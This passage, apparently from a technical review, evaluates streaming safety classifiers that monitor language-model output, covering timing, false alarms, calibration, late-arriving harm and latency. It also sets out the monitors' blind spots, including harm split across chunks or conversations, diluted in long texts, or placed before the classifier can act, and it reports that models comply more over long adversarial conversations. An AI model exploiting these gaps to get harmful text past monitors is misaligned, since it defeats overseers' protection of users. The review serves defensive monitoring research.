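Another streaming method leads only because of the same benchmark, SafeRLHF. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses features inside the complete-text Qwen3Guard that are more active on unsafe text than on safe text, and scores each token with a weighted sum of about 32 of them. Its score averaged 84.3 on three response benchmarks, compared with 77.7 for the original classifier applied to the whole response. But the score rose from 63.2 to 88.8 on SafeRLHF and fell by two to four points on the other two. Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 93.2 for the complete-text Qwen3Guard on a benchmark also called SafeRLHF, presumably because they used a different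 selection of responses or labels. Averages that include SafeRLHF are therefore hard to compare across papers.

Differences of a point or two mean little in any case. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 made on the benchmarks, and judged only two-thirds of them to be real mistakes by the classifier. In the rest, the benchmark's label was wrong or followed a different policy. They also found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark would inflate the average F1 by about three points, as much as streaming costs Qwen3Guard. (They used one rule throughout, since a deployed classifier can't know which benchmark a request resembles.)

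### Flagging the request instead of the response

A streaming classifier can appear fast and accurate without using the response. Lenin and colleagues found this when they gave the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. It got only 13.9% of the pairs right. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well by judging the request alone. It tended to flag the response at or near the first token, whether the model had refused, given historical background or complied.

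The researchers retrained a copy on matched pairs and averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, with the largest gains on XSTest and WildGuardTest, the two benchmarks with the most safe replies to alarming requests. False positives fell from 1,465 to 912. That is still about 14% of the roughly 6,360 safe responses in the six benchmarks, but the benchmarks' makers chose many of those responses for their difficulty.

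The pair test can also be misleading. In an early attempt at retraining, the share of pairs handled correctly jumped to 88%, but the average F1 rose by only 0.16 points. The safe and unsafe answers in those pairs came from different models, and Lenin and colleagues suspect the classifier had partly learned to tell the models' writing styles apart.

### On time, late or never

The best public evidence on timing comes from the 813 unsafe responses in which annotators marked the earliest harmful sentence. Kavumba and colleagues count a classifier as on time if its first flag comes at or before the last token of the marked sentence. A first flag after that is late, and a response with no flag is a miss. They chose the end of the sentence because its first words are usually neutral and the annotators had not marked an exact token.

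| | On time | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% (753) | 2.5% (20) | 4.9% (40) |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 89.9% (731) | 2.2% (18) | 7.9% (64) |

StreamGuard caught harm on time in 22 more responses than Qwen3Guard. Its smaller versions also beat the Qwen3Guard versions closest to them in size, so the lead is probably real, though modest. Both classifiers missed harm altogether more often than they caught it late, so checking more often would help little on this test.

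"On time" is a generous standard. If the service shows each token immediately, the user may have read the whole harmful sentence before an on-time flag. The definition also has no penalty for flagging too early, so a classifier that flagged every response at the first token would be on time in all 813 cases. The test set contains no harmless responses that would expose such a classifier. (Precision is 100% by construction, so the F1 of 97.5 that StreamGuard gets here only restates its recall of 95.1%.)

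StreamGuard's better timing does not seem to come from flagging more responses overall. On XSTest, it flagged 4.5% of the harmless responses and Qwen3Guard flagged 4.6%, or about 17 of 368 in each case.

The Qwen3Guard Technical Report uses a stricter measure, which requires the first flag to fall inside the marked sentence. Its streaming classifier met this requirement in nearly 86% of the responses. Another test used 569 samples that included the longer, less orderly reasoning a model writes before its answer. The classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

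Fang and colleagues had annotators mark individual tokens in 300 responses, chosen because the harmful part was easy to locate. Both Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the streaming content monitor (the classifier that learned from labelled words) tended to stop a response before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues see this as a sign that the two classifiers react to isolated keywords, but the classifiers may instead be correctly predicting harm before it appears. Early flags on harmful responses are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires testing the classifiers on harmless responses with the same keywords.

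### A high score after 18% of the response

*From Judgment to Interference* reports that its largest streaming content monitor, with 7 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 of 97.5 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses). It also reports that harmful responses were stopped after 18% of their tokens on average, with about half stopped within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. The monitor still has to read every harmless response to the end, because it cannot declare the rest safe partway through.

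Much of this success comes from the test set, which the researchers had filtered in a way that probably removed the difficult harmless responses. Fang and colleagues tested the same monitor on three other benchmarks, where its F1 on harmful responses averaged 74.5, compared with 97.2 on its own test set. Qwen3Guard's streaming versions averaged between 74.6 and 77.0 on those benchmarks. The streaming content monitor is therefore a respectable classifier, but the 97.5 is weak evidence of how well it would do on other text.

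### Harmful text that escapes before the stop

These timing measures don't show whether the user has already learned something dangerous by the time the response stops. Anthropic examined this in 2025 for two classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to automated jailbreak attempts.

The researchers then took the attempts that only the output classifier had blocked and cut each answer at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, leaving the text that a user would have seen. They used a language model to compare each fragment with the answer that a model without safety training gave to the same harmful question. The language model labeled 117 fragments harmful, so a user would have seen harmful text before the stop in 1.17% of the attempts.

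The 1.17% is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including those that the input classifier blocked before the model began to answer. The share that leaked something harmful must be higher among answers stopped partway through, but Anthropic did not publish the number needed to calculate it. Another 330 attempts got past both classifiers, so complete misses outnumbered late stops, as in the timing test.

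The figure also depends on the language model's judgement of what counts as harmful. The first three steps of a ten-step procedure may look harmless beside the full answer, but an attacker could collect the other steps in later conversations. The automated attacks were not designed to exploit this. A determined attacker might also ask for the crucial detail first, so that it appears before the classifier has enough evidence to act.

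### Full-response classifiers on unfinished text

An operator with a good classifier for complete responses might be tempted to run it on every prefix. The researchers behind the streaming content monitor tested this by training several ordinary classifiers on complete responses, then using them both ways:

| Classifier | Harmless responses flagged, complete text | Harmless responses flagged, prefixes | Macro F1, complete text | Macro F1, prefixes |
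|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4B) | 3.1% | 9.3% | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 3.2% | 12.4% | 95.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 1.9% | 20.8% | 98.2 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 6.7% | 36.8% | 92.8 | 78.6 |

Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from false alarms. The largest model flagged over a third of the harmless responses when it read them as they grew, even though the researchers let each classifier wait for up to ten flags before stopping. It also caught more of the harmful responses (98.4% instead of 92.3%), as expected of a classifier that has become too quick to flag. The 7-billion-parameter streaming content monitor, which started from the same base model, flagged only 2.3% of the harmless responses.

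In Yu and colleagues' tests on StreamSafe, the complete-text version of Qwen3Guard performed much as WildGuard had. Its F1 was 95.3 on full responses, but when it checked responses repeatedly as they grew, it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses at some point, compared with 12.6% for the streaming version. SentGuard's rate works out to about 4.8%, although it had the advantage of being trained on StreamSafe.

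StreamSafe is an extreme case. On WildGuardTest, the complete-text version flagged 7.9% of safe responses and the streaming version flagged 4.0%. On BeaverTails, the rates were 14.0% and 10.8%. Many StreamSafe examples include the model's reasoning, which may spell out why a request is dangerous before the model refuses. A classifier built for finished answers could easily mistake that reasoning for the answer itself.

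A more capable general-purpose model does not solve the problem by itself. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge the prefixes without special training or examples, it flagged 7.4% of the safe responses in StreamSafe and 24.6% of those in BeaverTails. Some of these flags may reflect disagreement with the benchmark's labels.

### The problem of repeated checks

The number of checks affects even a classifier that is well suited to prefixes. If each check has a probability q of wrongly flagging a harmless response, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in n checks is

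1 − (1 − q)^n

The average response in Yu and colleagues' latency test has 160 tokens, which their software splits into 16 chunks. If each check had a 0.1% error rate, checking every token would wrongly stop 14.8% of harmless responses of this length, compared with 1.6% if checks ran only at the end of each chunk. Checking every token would wrongly stop 86% of harmless responses with 2,000 tokens. To wrongly stop only 1% of harmless responses over 160 checks, the error rate per check would have to be about 0.006%.

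In practice, checks on the same response are strongly correlated. The prefix at token 101 is the prefix at token 100 with one more token, so a classifier that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the other. The share of responses with at least one error could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the errors fell in the same few responses, to 16%, if no two errors fell in the same response. An operator can't work out this share from the error rate per check and has to measure it on whole responses.

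The comparison between 160 checks and 16 also assumes that the two kinds of check are equally reliable. A classifier that reads whole sentences may make fewer mistakes per check because it never has to classify half a phrase, or it may make more if its threshold is lower. It has the advantage of running fewer checks, but it can't act in the middle of a sentence.

### Requiring more than one flag

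One remedy is to ignore isolated spikes, as Cunningham and colleagues do by averaging scores and Qwen3Guard does with its two-in-a-row rule. If errors were independent and occurred on 0.1% of tokens, the chance of two consecutive errors somewhere in 160 tokens would be only about 0.016%.

Correlation between false flags removes most of this benefit. Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.1%, but half of all false flags are followed by another on the next token. About 7.7% of harmless responses would then have at least one false flag, and about 4% would have two in a row, so the rule would roughly halve the false alarms instead of nearly eliminating them. The rule works well when single words trigger the false flags, but poorly when the classifier gets the whole topic wrong.

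Waiting for more flagged tokens reduces false alarms but misses more harm. When the streaming content monitor waited for 10 harmful tokens instead of 1, its precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while its recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

A rule that needs a long run of high scores can't catch very short harmful responses, such as a one-word "Yes" to a user who asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. Missing them hardly affects benchmark scores because such answers are rare in the test sets. Lenin and colleagues therefore designed HaloGuard 2.0 to stop a response after either one token with a score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens with scores of at least 0.70. Their multilingual version requires three consecutive tokens, so it can't flag anything shorter.

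### Calibrating on whole responses

The more general solution is to choose the threshold by counting false alarms per response. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define a false alarm as a flag at any step of a safe response. To calibrate a classifier this way, an operator runs it on a set of safe responses and records the highest harm score that each one reaches. The threshold is then the lowest value that satisfies

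(number of safe responses that cross it + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe responses and ε is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 safe responses and a target of 1%, at most nine may cross the threshold. With a target of 0.1%, none may.

This accounts for repeated checks without assuming anything about correlation, because the highest score already reflects every chance the classifier had to err in that response. The "+ 1" adjusts slightly for the limited sample, and the guaranteed rate holds on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also test a more cautious version, which keeps the rate below ε for all but a chosen small fraction of calibration sets. It needs a higher threshold and usually more data.

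The guarantee depends on future traffic resembling the calibration set. If a service calibrates on everyday chat and then attracts many toxicologists, its false-alarm rate will probably rise. An operator can use the same method to limit missed harm instead, but one threshold can't guarantee both limits.

### Sequential testing

Statisticians have long studied how to examine accumulating evidence repeatedly without raising too many false alarms. Their methods are known as sequential tests, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models. Schirmer and colleagues compared their simple threshold with one such method, the e-valuator, which Sadhuka and others proposed in 2025. It tracks a ratio:

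M_t = P(scores so far | unsafe response) / P(scores so far | safe response)

A value of 20 means that the scores would be 20 times as likely if the response were unsafe as if it were safe. In safe responses, M_t is a martingale, like the ideal judge's probability in the first section, and its average is 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep false alarms to at most 1% of safe responses, the monitor therefore stops a response when M_t reaches 100. This limit doesn't depend on the number of checks, so it holds for a response of any length.

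The two probabilities are unknown in practice, so the e-valuator estimates their ratio with a separate small classifier for each step. Errors in these estimates can break the guarantee. In an experiment on mathematical solutions written by a Mistral model, one version exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at the 5% and 10% settings. A second version avoids this by choosing its stopping value from the highest ratios that held-out correct solutions reached, so it again relies on calibration on whole sequences.

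Schirmer and colleagues tested the detection of harmful content on two datasets. The first was FineHarm, where a streaming content monitor supplied the scores. The second was a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, and Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. All the methods kept false alarms within their limits. The simple threshold caught more harm on FineHarm, while the second version of the e-valuator caught more in the conversations. The simple threshold raised its alarms earlier on both datasets.

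The choice of statistical method mattered less than the quality of the scores. On FineHarm, the monitors used a classifier trained on that dataset to judge individual tokens, and they caught nearly all of the harmful responses. In the conversations, they relied on Llama Guard, which had no such training, and caught fewer than 80% even at the looser false-alarm settings. Calibration can limit how many harmless responses a classifier stops, but it can't help the classifier recognise harm that its scores don't reflect.

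## Harm that becomes apparent only late in a response

The timing results so far come mostly from responses that are harmful from the first sentence. A classifier can do well on those by recognising a dangerous request and a willing answer. The usual tests contain few responses that start harmlessly and turn harmful later, or that become harmful only as their parts add up.

### How harm can arrive late

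A website about detective novels might use a monitor to block spoilers. A review could spend nine paragraphs on the setting and the prose, then name the murderer in the tenth. The harm appears late but is obvious when it does, and a monitor that read only the tenth paragraph would catch it. *From Judgment to Interference* gives a real example, in which an answer explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway.

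Another review reveals the murderer's identity only through two details combined. An early paragraph mentions that the murderer is left-handed, and a much later one mentions that the gardener is the only left-handed character. The monitor can detect the spoiler only if it still has access to the first detail when it processes the second.

Detail can also build up gradually. A review of a murder mystery reveals little when it rules out one of ten suspects, but it identifies the murderer once it has ruled out nine. No sentence clearly marks the start of the harm, and two careful readers might draw the line at the sixth suspect or the eighth.

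The purpose of a computer program is often unclear until the end, because programmers usually define the parts before they use them. Suppose a script makes a compressed copy of every file in a folder and deletes the originals. Its first forty lines could be the same whether its last lines move the copies to a backup disk, which tidies the folder, or delete them too, which destroys the user's files.

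A response can also look harmful at first and turn out to be harmless. A review might open with "The gardener did it", which looks like a spoiler, and continue "is what most readers believe until the last chapter". A monitor that reacted to the opening would cut off a harmless review, the kind of error that *FreoStream* attributes to missing future text.

Later text can't always make an alarming opening harmless. A rebuttal can turn a quoted insult into part of a criticism, but once a response has disclosed a password or a working procedure, readers can use it regardless of what follows. A monitor therefore has more reason to wait when the concern is offensive language than when it is dangerous information.

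### How little late harm the usual tests contain

QwenGuardTest, the main public timing test, contains 813 unsafe responses. Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked harm is in the first sentence in 91% of them, so only about 73 turn harmful later.

The 73 responses in which harm became apparent late are too few to show how well a classifier handles such cases. StreamGuard missed the harm or flagged it late in 60 of the 813 responses. Its on-time rate for late harm would be 18% if all 60 failures were among the 73 late cases, and 100% if none were. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard had 82 such failures, so its on-time rate for late harm could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

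Harm can also appear early in the responses used as training data, as it did for the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. Models with weakened safety training wrote many of the harmful responses, and Lenin and colleagues explain that such models tend to start answering immediately. The data for their multilingual version had labels only for whole responses, so the team treated every unsafe response in it as harmful from the first token.

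The harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly through the responses, but the harm can still begin early. A harmful response has about 21 sentences on average, and about 46% of them are harmful. If the harmful sentences fell at random, the first would come at about the second sentence. Real harmful sentences probably cluster, so some responses will become harmful later than this.

Test sets also leave out some kinds of late harm because of how researchers choose examples. The Qwen team dropped responses with conflicting marks, and Fang and colleagues chose responses in which the harm was easy to locate. These choices make the labels more reliable, but they tend to exclude responses in which detail builds up gradually, because annotators would often disagree about those.

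Late harm is rare in these collections, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use because many of their harmful responses come from models with little or no safety training. In the Microsoft exchanges, which came from ordinary commercial models, the harm often appeared in long, otherwise acceptable answers. Late harm may therefore be more common in real products than in benchmarks.

### Detection sentence by sentence

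Yu and colleagues measured how many unsafe responses each classifier had flagged by the end of each sentence (in their tests, a chunk of about ten tokens). The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard. The "mean" columns give the average number of the sentence where the first flag came.

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, by sentence 1 | Qwen3Guard, by sentence 2 | Qwen3Guard, mean | SentGuard, by sentence 1 | SentGuard, by sentence 2 | SentGuard, mean |
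|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 76.5% | 92.0% | 1.5 | 96.4% | 98.3% | 1.1 |
| XSTest | 74.4% | 89.7% | 2.1 | 89.7% | 92.3% | 1.3 |
| BeaverTails | 64.6% | 76.6% | 2.5 | 76.3% | 83.5% | 2.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 33.8% | 52.8% | 13.2 | 83.5% | 88.7% | 2.6 |
| StreamSafe | 25.7% | 36.9% | 3.8 | 54.6% | 89.8% | 1.7 |

SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences across the five benchmarks, compared with 69.6% for Qwen3Guard. Yu and colleagues counted SentGuard's "uncertain" verdicts as flags, which helps it flag early.

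The means are harder to interpret because, according to the paper's formula, they cover only the responses that a classifier eventually flagged. A classifier could therefore improve its mean by never flagging the difficult responses.

Judging by the published numbers, the mean of 13.2 was probably calculated differently. Qwen3Guard had flagged 191 of the 284 unsafe responses in WildGuardTest by the sixth sentence, and its F1 and false-positive rate on that benchmark imply that it flags about 213 in all. For the mean over those 213 to be 13.2, the last 22 flags would have to come at about sentence 110 on average. But the responses average only about 47 sentences, as estimated from the number of tokens SentGuard saved by stopping them early.

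The figures fit better if a missed response counts as detected at its last sentence. The 93 responses that Qwen3Guard had not flagged by sentence six would then need an average detection point of about sentence 36, which is plausible for responses of this length.

If so, each miss adds about 47 to the total on WildGuardTest but about 11 on Safe-RLHF, where the responses are shorter. The mean of 13.2 then mostly reflects missed responses and long texts. The median is less sensitive to both. Qwen3Guard flagged the median unsafe response at the first sentence on Safe-RLHF, the second on WildGuardTest, and the third or fourth on StreamSafe. By the median, it was slowest on StreamSafe, though its mean there was much lower than on WildGuardTest.

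### Late harm or a weak classifier

A late flag can mean that the harm came late or that the classifier was slow to recognise it. Comparing several classifiers on the same responses helps distinguish between the two.

On WildGuardTest, late detection was mostly due to the classifier. By the end of the first sentence, Qwen3Guard's streaming version had flagged 34% of the unsafe responses, while its complete-text version had flagged 64%, WildGuard 65% and SentGuard 83%. Most of these responses therefore contained enough evidence in roughly the first ten tokens for at least one classifier to flag them.

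That evidence may not have been the harm itself. Ten tokens is barely enough for "Sure, here is how to do that", but after a dangerous request, this opening shows that the model is complying. SentGuard can use this clue because its input also includes the request. It flagged only 4.5% of the safe responses in WildGuardTest, many of which answer alarming prompts, so it wasn't simply flagging every dangerous request. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard was trained to wait until the text itself is harmful, so some of its slowness is deliberate.

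On StreamSafe, the harm probably comes later in the response. The eight classifiers that Yu and colleagues tested flagged between 8% and 55% of the unsafe responses at the first sentence, and between 63% and 96% by the fourth.

Adding unfinished responses to SentGuard's training data raised its first-sentence detection from 54% to 83% on WildGuardTest, but only from 50% to 55% on StreamSafe. Versions built on language models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters all scored about 54% at the first sentence on StreamSafe. The most likely explanation is that the first sentence of many StreamSafe responses contains nothing that should be flagged.

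Even in StreamSafe, few responses turn harmful very late. SentGuard had flagged 99.8% of the dataset's unsafe responses by the sixth sentence, or about 60 tokens into responses that average roughly 180. This doesn't test whether a monitor would catch a long report that turns harmful on its fourth page.

### Tests that turn harmful partway

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, introduces SingStreamBench, a benchmark with more late harm. The researchers started with harmful exchanges and had language models write harmless material, such as background information or answers to other questions, to go before the harmful part. They also included safe responses, some of which share an opening with a harmful one. A language model then judged each response sentence by sentence and marked the point at which the text so far became unsafe. People checked 210 of the examples,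 and a larger version has 2,428.

The team compared classifiers by token-level AUC, the chance that a token from the harmful part of a response scores higher than a token from safe text. Three of the four classifiers in the table are probes on the same model, trained on the same data. The first two differ only in the training loss. One weights every token equally, while the other uses the softmax weights from Cunningham and colleagues, which put little weight on the harmless opening of a harmful response.

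| Classifier | FineHarm | SingStreamBench | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming (8B) | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.845 |
| Probe with equal weights | 0.947 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| Probe with softmax weights | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.929 |

The four perform almost equally on FineHarm but differ widely on SingStreamBench. Softmax weights improved the probe's AUC by 0.009 on FineHarm and by 0.036 on SingStreamBench, so a developer who tested only on FineHarm would have missed most of the benefit. SingProbe uses a variant that starts with nearly equal weights and shifts weight towards the highest-scoring tokens as the scores spread out. This keeps random high scores early in training from reinforcing themselves.

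The comparison with Qwen3Guard is harder to interpret because the Ant Group team both built the benchmark and trained the probes on its own data. Joining separate texts may also make late harm easier to detect than in natural responses, since the style can change abruptly where the harmful text begins.

Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 matched pairs, each with one safe response and one that turns harmful only partway through. The first version of the classifier flagged both responses in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged the harmful response, the first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

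Retraining on responses with safe openings helped, but it lowered the benchmark scores. In an early round, the retrained classifier had a recall of 72.6% on harm that began partway through, and an average F1 of 76.3 on the standard benchmarks. Averaging its weights equally with the original's raised the F1 to 81.0 but cut the recall on late harm to 47.6%. They released a later version of the equal average, and suggest that an operator who cares more about catching harm early may prefer a mixture closer to the retrained model. (The pairs came from the same process as the retraining data, so the gain in recall is probably too generous.)

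### Harm in long texts

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested whether classifiers still detect a harmful passage when it is a small part of a long text. They inserted short labelled passages into Wikipedia text to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 configurations of existing classifiers, average recall fell from 73% at the shortest length to 23% at the longest. For the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, recall fell from 85% to 69% at 4,096 words and 18% at 32,768.

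To find out how much of this was due to length alone, the researchers also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss in the main test came from dilution, meaning that the harmful passage made up a shrinking share of the text. In the six classifiers they examined internally, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five.

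The result matters most for long documents, reasoning traces and the records of AI agents, since ordinary chat answers rarely reach thousands of words. It is less direct evidence about streaming, because a classifier whose flags are final can be affected by harmless text before the harmful passage but shouldn't be affected by harmless text after it.

Harm can appear late in a reasoning trace, but a trace can also look harmful early and end in a refusal. The model may restate a dangerous request, consider how to answer it and then decline several hundred tokens later. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 only on final answers and regard reasoning traces as a different kind of input. Qwen3Guard's developers trained its streaming version on reasoning traces but still found harm harder to detect there than in final answers.

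Longer output may also be harmful more often. *TrustLDM* (2026) found that harmful output rose from about 1% of responses at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024, and suggested that longer texts give a model more chances to drift. But it tested diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, so this does not show that the harm came at the end.

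The evidence is thinnest for code. QwenGuardTest, StreamSafe and SingStreamBench all mark the start of harm by sentence, a unit that suits prose better than programs. The Ant Group team ran its probes on answers to short programming exercises and four other sets of harmless questions, and the probes wrongly flagged at most 0.04% of the answers on average. Ordinary code therefore seems unlikely to set off a false alarm, but this test could not show whether the probes would recognise a destructive program.

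Harm can also build up over a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models against a persistent simulated user. The models refused harmful requests at first but became much more likely to comply as the conversation went on. In one set of long conversations, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by a depth of 11.

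Later in those conversations, Llama Guard rated around half or more of the user's messages as safe, but the model's replies were less safe than the messages. The paper suggests that once a model has begun to go along with a harmful aim, its earlier replies make it more likely to continue. A monitor that reads only the latest message and reply may see an ordinary follow-up question and miss the purpose established in earlier turns.

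### How much of the text a monitor should read

Checking a long text in smaller pieces helps a monitor find a harmful passage, but the monitor needs a wider view to find harm that shows only when clues are combined. Chen and colleagues split long texts into chunks and checked each one, so that a harmful passage made up a larger share of what the classifier read. When they chose settings according to the text's length, this improved the average result of six classifiers by 22% across five benchmarks.

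A monitor that checks each chunk of a response separately can miss clues that are harmful only together. If one chunk contains the fact that the murderer is left-handed and another contains the fact that the gardener is left-handed, neither chunk is a spoiler on its own.

A classifier that reads only recent text can also miss harm that builds up over a response. Suppose a response becomes dangerous once it has given six of ten necessary details, and each 100-token paragraph gives one. A classifier that reads only the last 300 tokens never has more than four details in view, even counting those it reads only in part. The operator could lower the threshold to flag three details, but the classifier would then also stop harmless answers that give only three.

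SentGuard avoids this problem by rereading the request and the whole response so far at the end of each sentence. HaloGuard 2.0 carries information forward instead. Of its 24 layers, 18 compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, and the other six can still access every earlier token. Both designs can connect distant clues in principle, but their developers trained them on texts of at most 2,048 tokens.

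For longer responses, HaloGuard 2.0 uses one window at the start and another at the end. Together they cover about 4,000 tokens, so the classifier skips about 2,000 tokens in the middle of a 6,000-token response. Neither window contains both ends of the response, so the classifier can't connect a clue in the first paragraph with one in the last.

Probes have an advantage here because they read the activations of a model that already has the conversation in its context. Even in the probe that averages its scores over 16 tokens, each score can reflect anything from the earlier text that the activations still encode. But the average leaves out older scores, so a series of slightly raised scores far apart will not add up to a flag.

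The streaming content monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* adds up warnings, because its count of harmful tokens never resets. But the count is the same whether nine different suspicions were ruled out or the same one was ruled out nine times. The monitor also misses harmful combinations of words when no single word scores above the threshold.

An operator worried about both kinds of harm could run one classifier on short pieces and another on the whole text so far. The second could run less often, for example at the end of each section of a long report. For code, it makes sense to run the full check when the program is complete, because half a program is often of little use.

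## Delay and computing cost

Every extra check uses computing power, but it doesn't always make the user wait longer. An operator has to track three quantities separately: the time until the user sees the first word, the time until the whole answer is ready, and the computation the monitor adds.

NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a post about the company's NeMo Guardrails software, uses "time to first token" for the wait between the request and the first token the model generates. The user only notices the wait until the first token appears on the screen, which can be several seconds longer if a monitor holds text back.

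People read about four or five words a second, which is slower than most models write. Someone reading a streamed answer therefore mainly notices the wait for the first word. They don't notice short pauses later because the text is already ahead of them. A program that feeds the answer into its next step usually has to wait for the last word, so only the total time matters. If an agent calls a model fifty times in a row, a one-second delay per call adds fifty seconds.

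### Checking the request first or in parallel

An input classifier adds less delay if it starts at the same time as the model than if it runs first. Suppose the classifier takes 0.1 seconds, and the model takes 0.3 seconds to read a request and write its first token. If the classifier runs first, the user waits 0.4 seconds for the first word, which is the sum of the two times. If both start together, the user waits 0.3 seconds, which is the longer of the two. With a slower classifier that takes 0.5 seconds, the wait is 0.8 seconds in sequence and 0.5 seconds in parallel.

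The parallel arrangement wastes some computation, since the model starts work on requests that the service then refuses. If the service refuses one request in a thousand, the waste is negligible. A better reason to run the classifier first is that a model acting as an agent could send an email in the half second before a slow classifier returned its result.

OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for its Guardrails toolkit, describes a cautious order in which the checks on the request run first, even when a developer turns on streaming, and only the checks on the output run alongside the text.

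If a model reasons before it answers, an input classifier can be fairly slow without anyone noticing. Ten seconds of reasoning before the first visible word is enough time for even a large classifier to finish.

### Checking the response

A service that wants to check every part of a response before showing it has three options. It can hold the whole response for one check at the end, stop the model after each chunk until a check clears it, or let the model write the next chunk while the monitor checks the last one. Yu and colleagues give a formula for the total time in each case. Let N be the number of tokens in the response, M the number of chunks, D the time for one check and v the number of tokens the model writes per second:

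final check: N/v + D

pausing: N/v + M · D

parallel: N/v + (M − 1) · Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

N/v is the time the model takes to write the response without a monitor. (N/M)/v is the time it takes to write one chunk, so Δ is the part of each check that is left after the model finishes writing the next chunk. The last check adds its full time because there is no next chunk to overlap with.

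In Yu and colleagues' tests, the average response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds on average. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, it needs 3.2 seconds for the response and 0.2 seconds for each chunk of ten tokens. A check fits easily into 0.2 seconds, so Δ is zero. Counting from the moment the model starts to write, the times are:

| Arrangement | First text visible | Response complete | Checks |
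|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | 0 |
| One check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 1 |
| Pause after each chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 16 |
| Check in parallel | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 16 |

The parallel arrangement shows text as early as pausing does and finishes as early as a single final check does. Compared with no monitor, the user waits about a fifth of a second longer for the first word, and most of that delay is the time the model takes to finish the first chunk.

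The sixteen checks still take 0.576 seconds of computing. Pausing makes the user wait for all of it, while the parallel arrangement moves nearly all of it to background hardware. The operator pays for sixteen checks either way. If the monitor reprocesses the whole response so far at each check, without saving its earlier work, it processes 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens, compared with 160 for a single check at the end.

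The parallel arrangement is better than a final check when a person is reading the answer, because text appears three seconds sooner. If a program needs the whole answer, both arrangements take the same total time, but checking only at the end requires a sixteenth as many checks.

Stopping unsafe responses early recovers some of the computation used for monitoring. On the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest, SentGuard made its first unsafe decision after 4.7% of the tokens on average, which saved about 451 tokens per response. On BeaverTails, it needed 27% of the tokens and saved 64. On ordinary traffic, these savings don't offset the computation that monitoring uses. If one response in a thousand is unsafe, saving 451 tokens on that response averages less than half a token per response overall.

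Yu and colleagues calculated these delays from replayed responses and an average check time, and did not measure a live service. Chunks vary in length, and a short one like "However," takes about 0.04 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second, which barely leaves time for a check. But if one check runs over, the monitor can catch up while the model writes the next long chunk, so small delays don't accumulate.

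Delays do accumulate when the model is consistently faster than the monitor. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31 milliseconds to write, so each of the first fifteen checks runs over by about 5 milliseconds. By the formula, the total delay rises from 36 to about 107 milliseconds, though the paper gives 102.5. That is still far less than the 576 milliseconds that pausing adds, and few users would notice either delay.

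### The size of a chunk

Larger chunks require fewer checks and give each check more context, but users wait longer for the first word. NVIDIA suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting made-up facts, and 128 tokens where speed matters more. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 4 seconds to write 200 tokens and about 2.6 seconds to write 128. The average response in Yu and colleagues' paper would fit in one 200-token chunk, so a service that held back each chunk for checking would in effect check that response once, at the end.

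NVIDIA's software has a setting that avoids this wait by showing text before checking it, as the asynchronous mode of Amazon's Bedrock does. The first word then appears almost immediately, but if the software checks text in chunks of 200 tokens, the user may see 200 tokens before the check begins. OpenAI's toolkit offers a similar choice.

Both toolkits hold back the whole response unless the developer turns on streaming. OpenAI recommends holding it back for applications that need high assurance and streaming it for low-risk applications where speed matters.

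### When the monitor falls behind

A classifier that checks every token has much less time for each check than SentGuard does. Kavumba and colleagues describe the limit with a ratio:

ρ = r / g

where r is the time for one check and g is the time the model takes to write one token. They consider a service that shows each token immediately while the monitor runs alongside. If ρ is below 1, a decision to block arrives before the next token would appear. If it is above 1, more tokens reach the user while the check is running:

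extra tokens = max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

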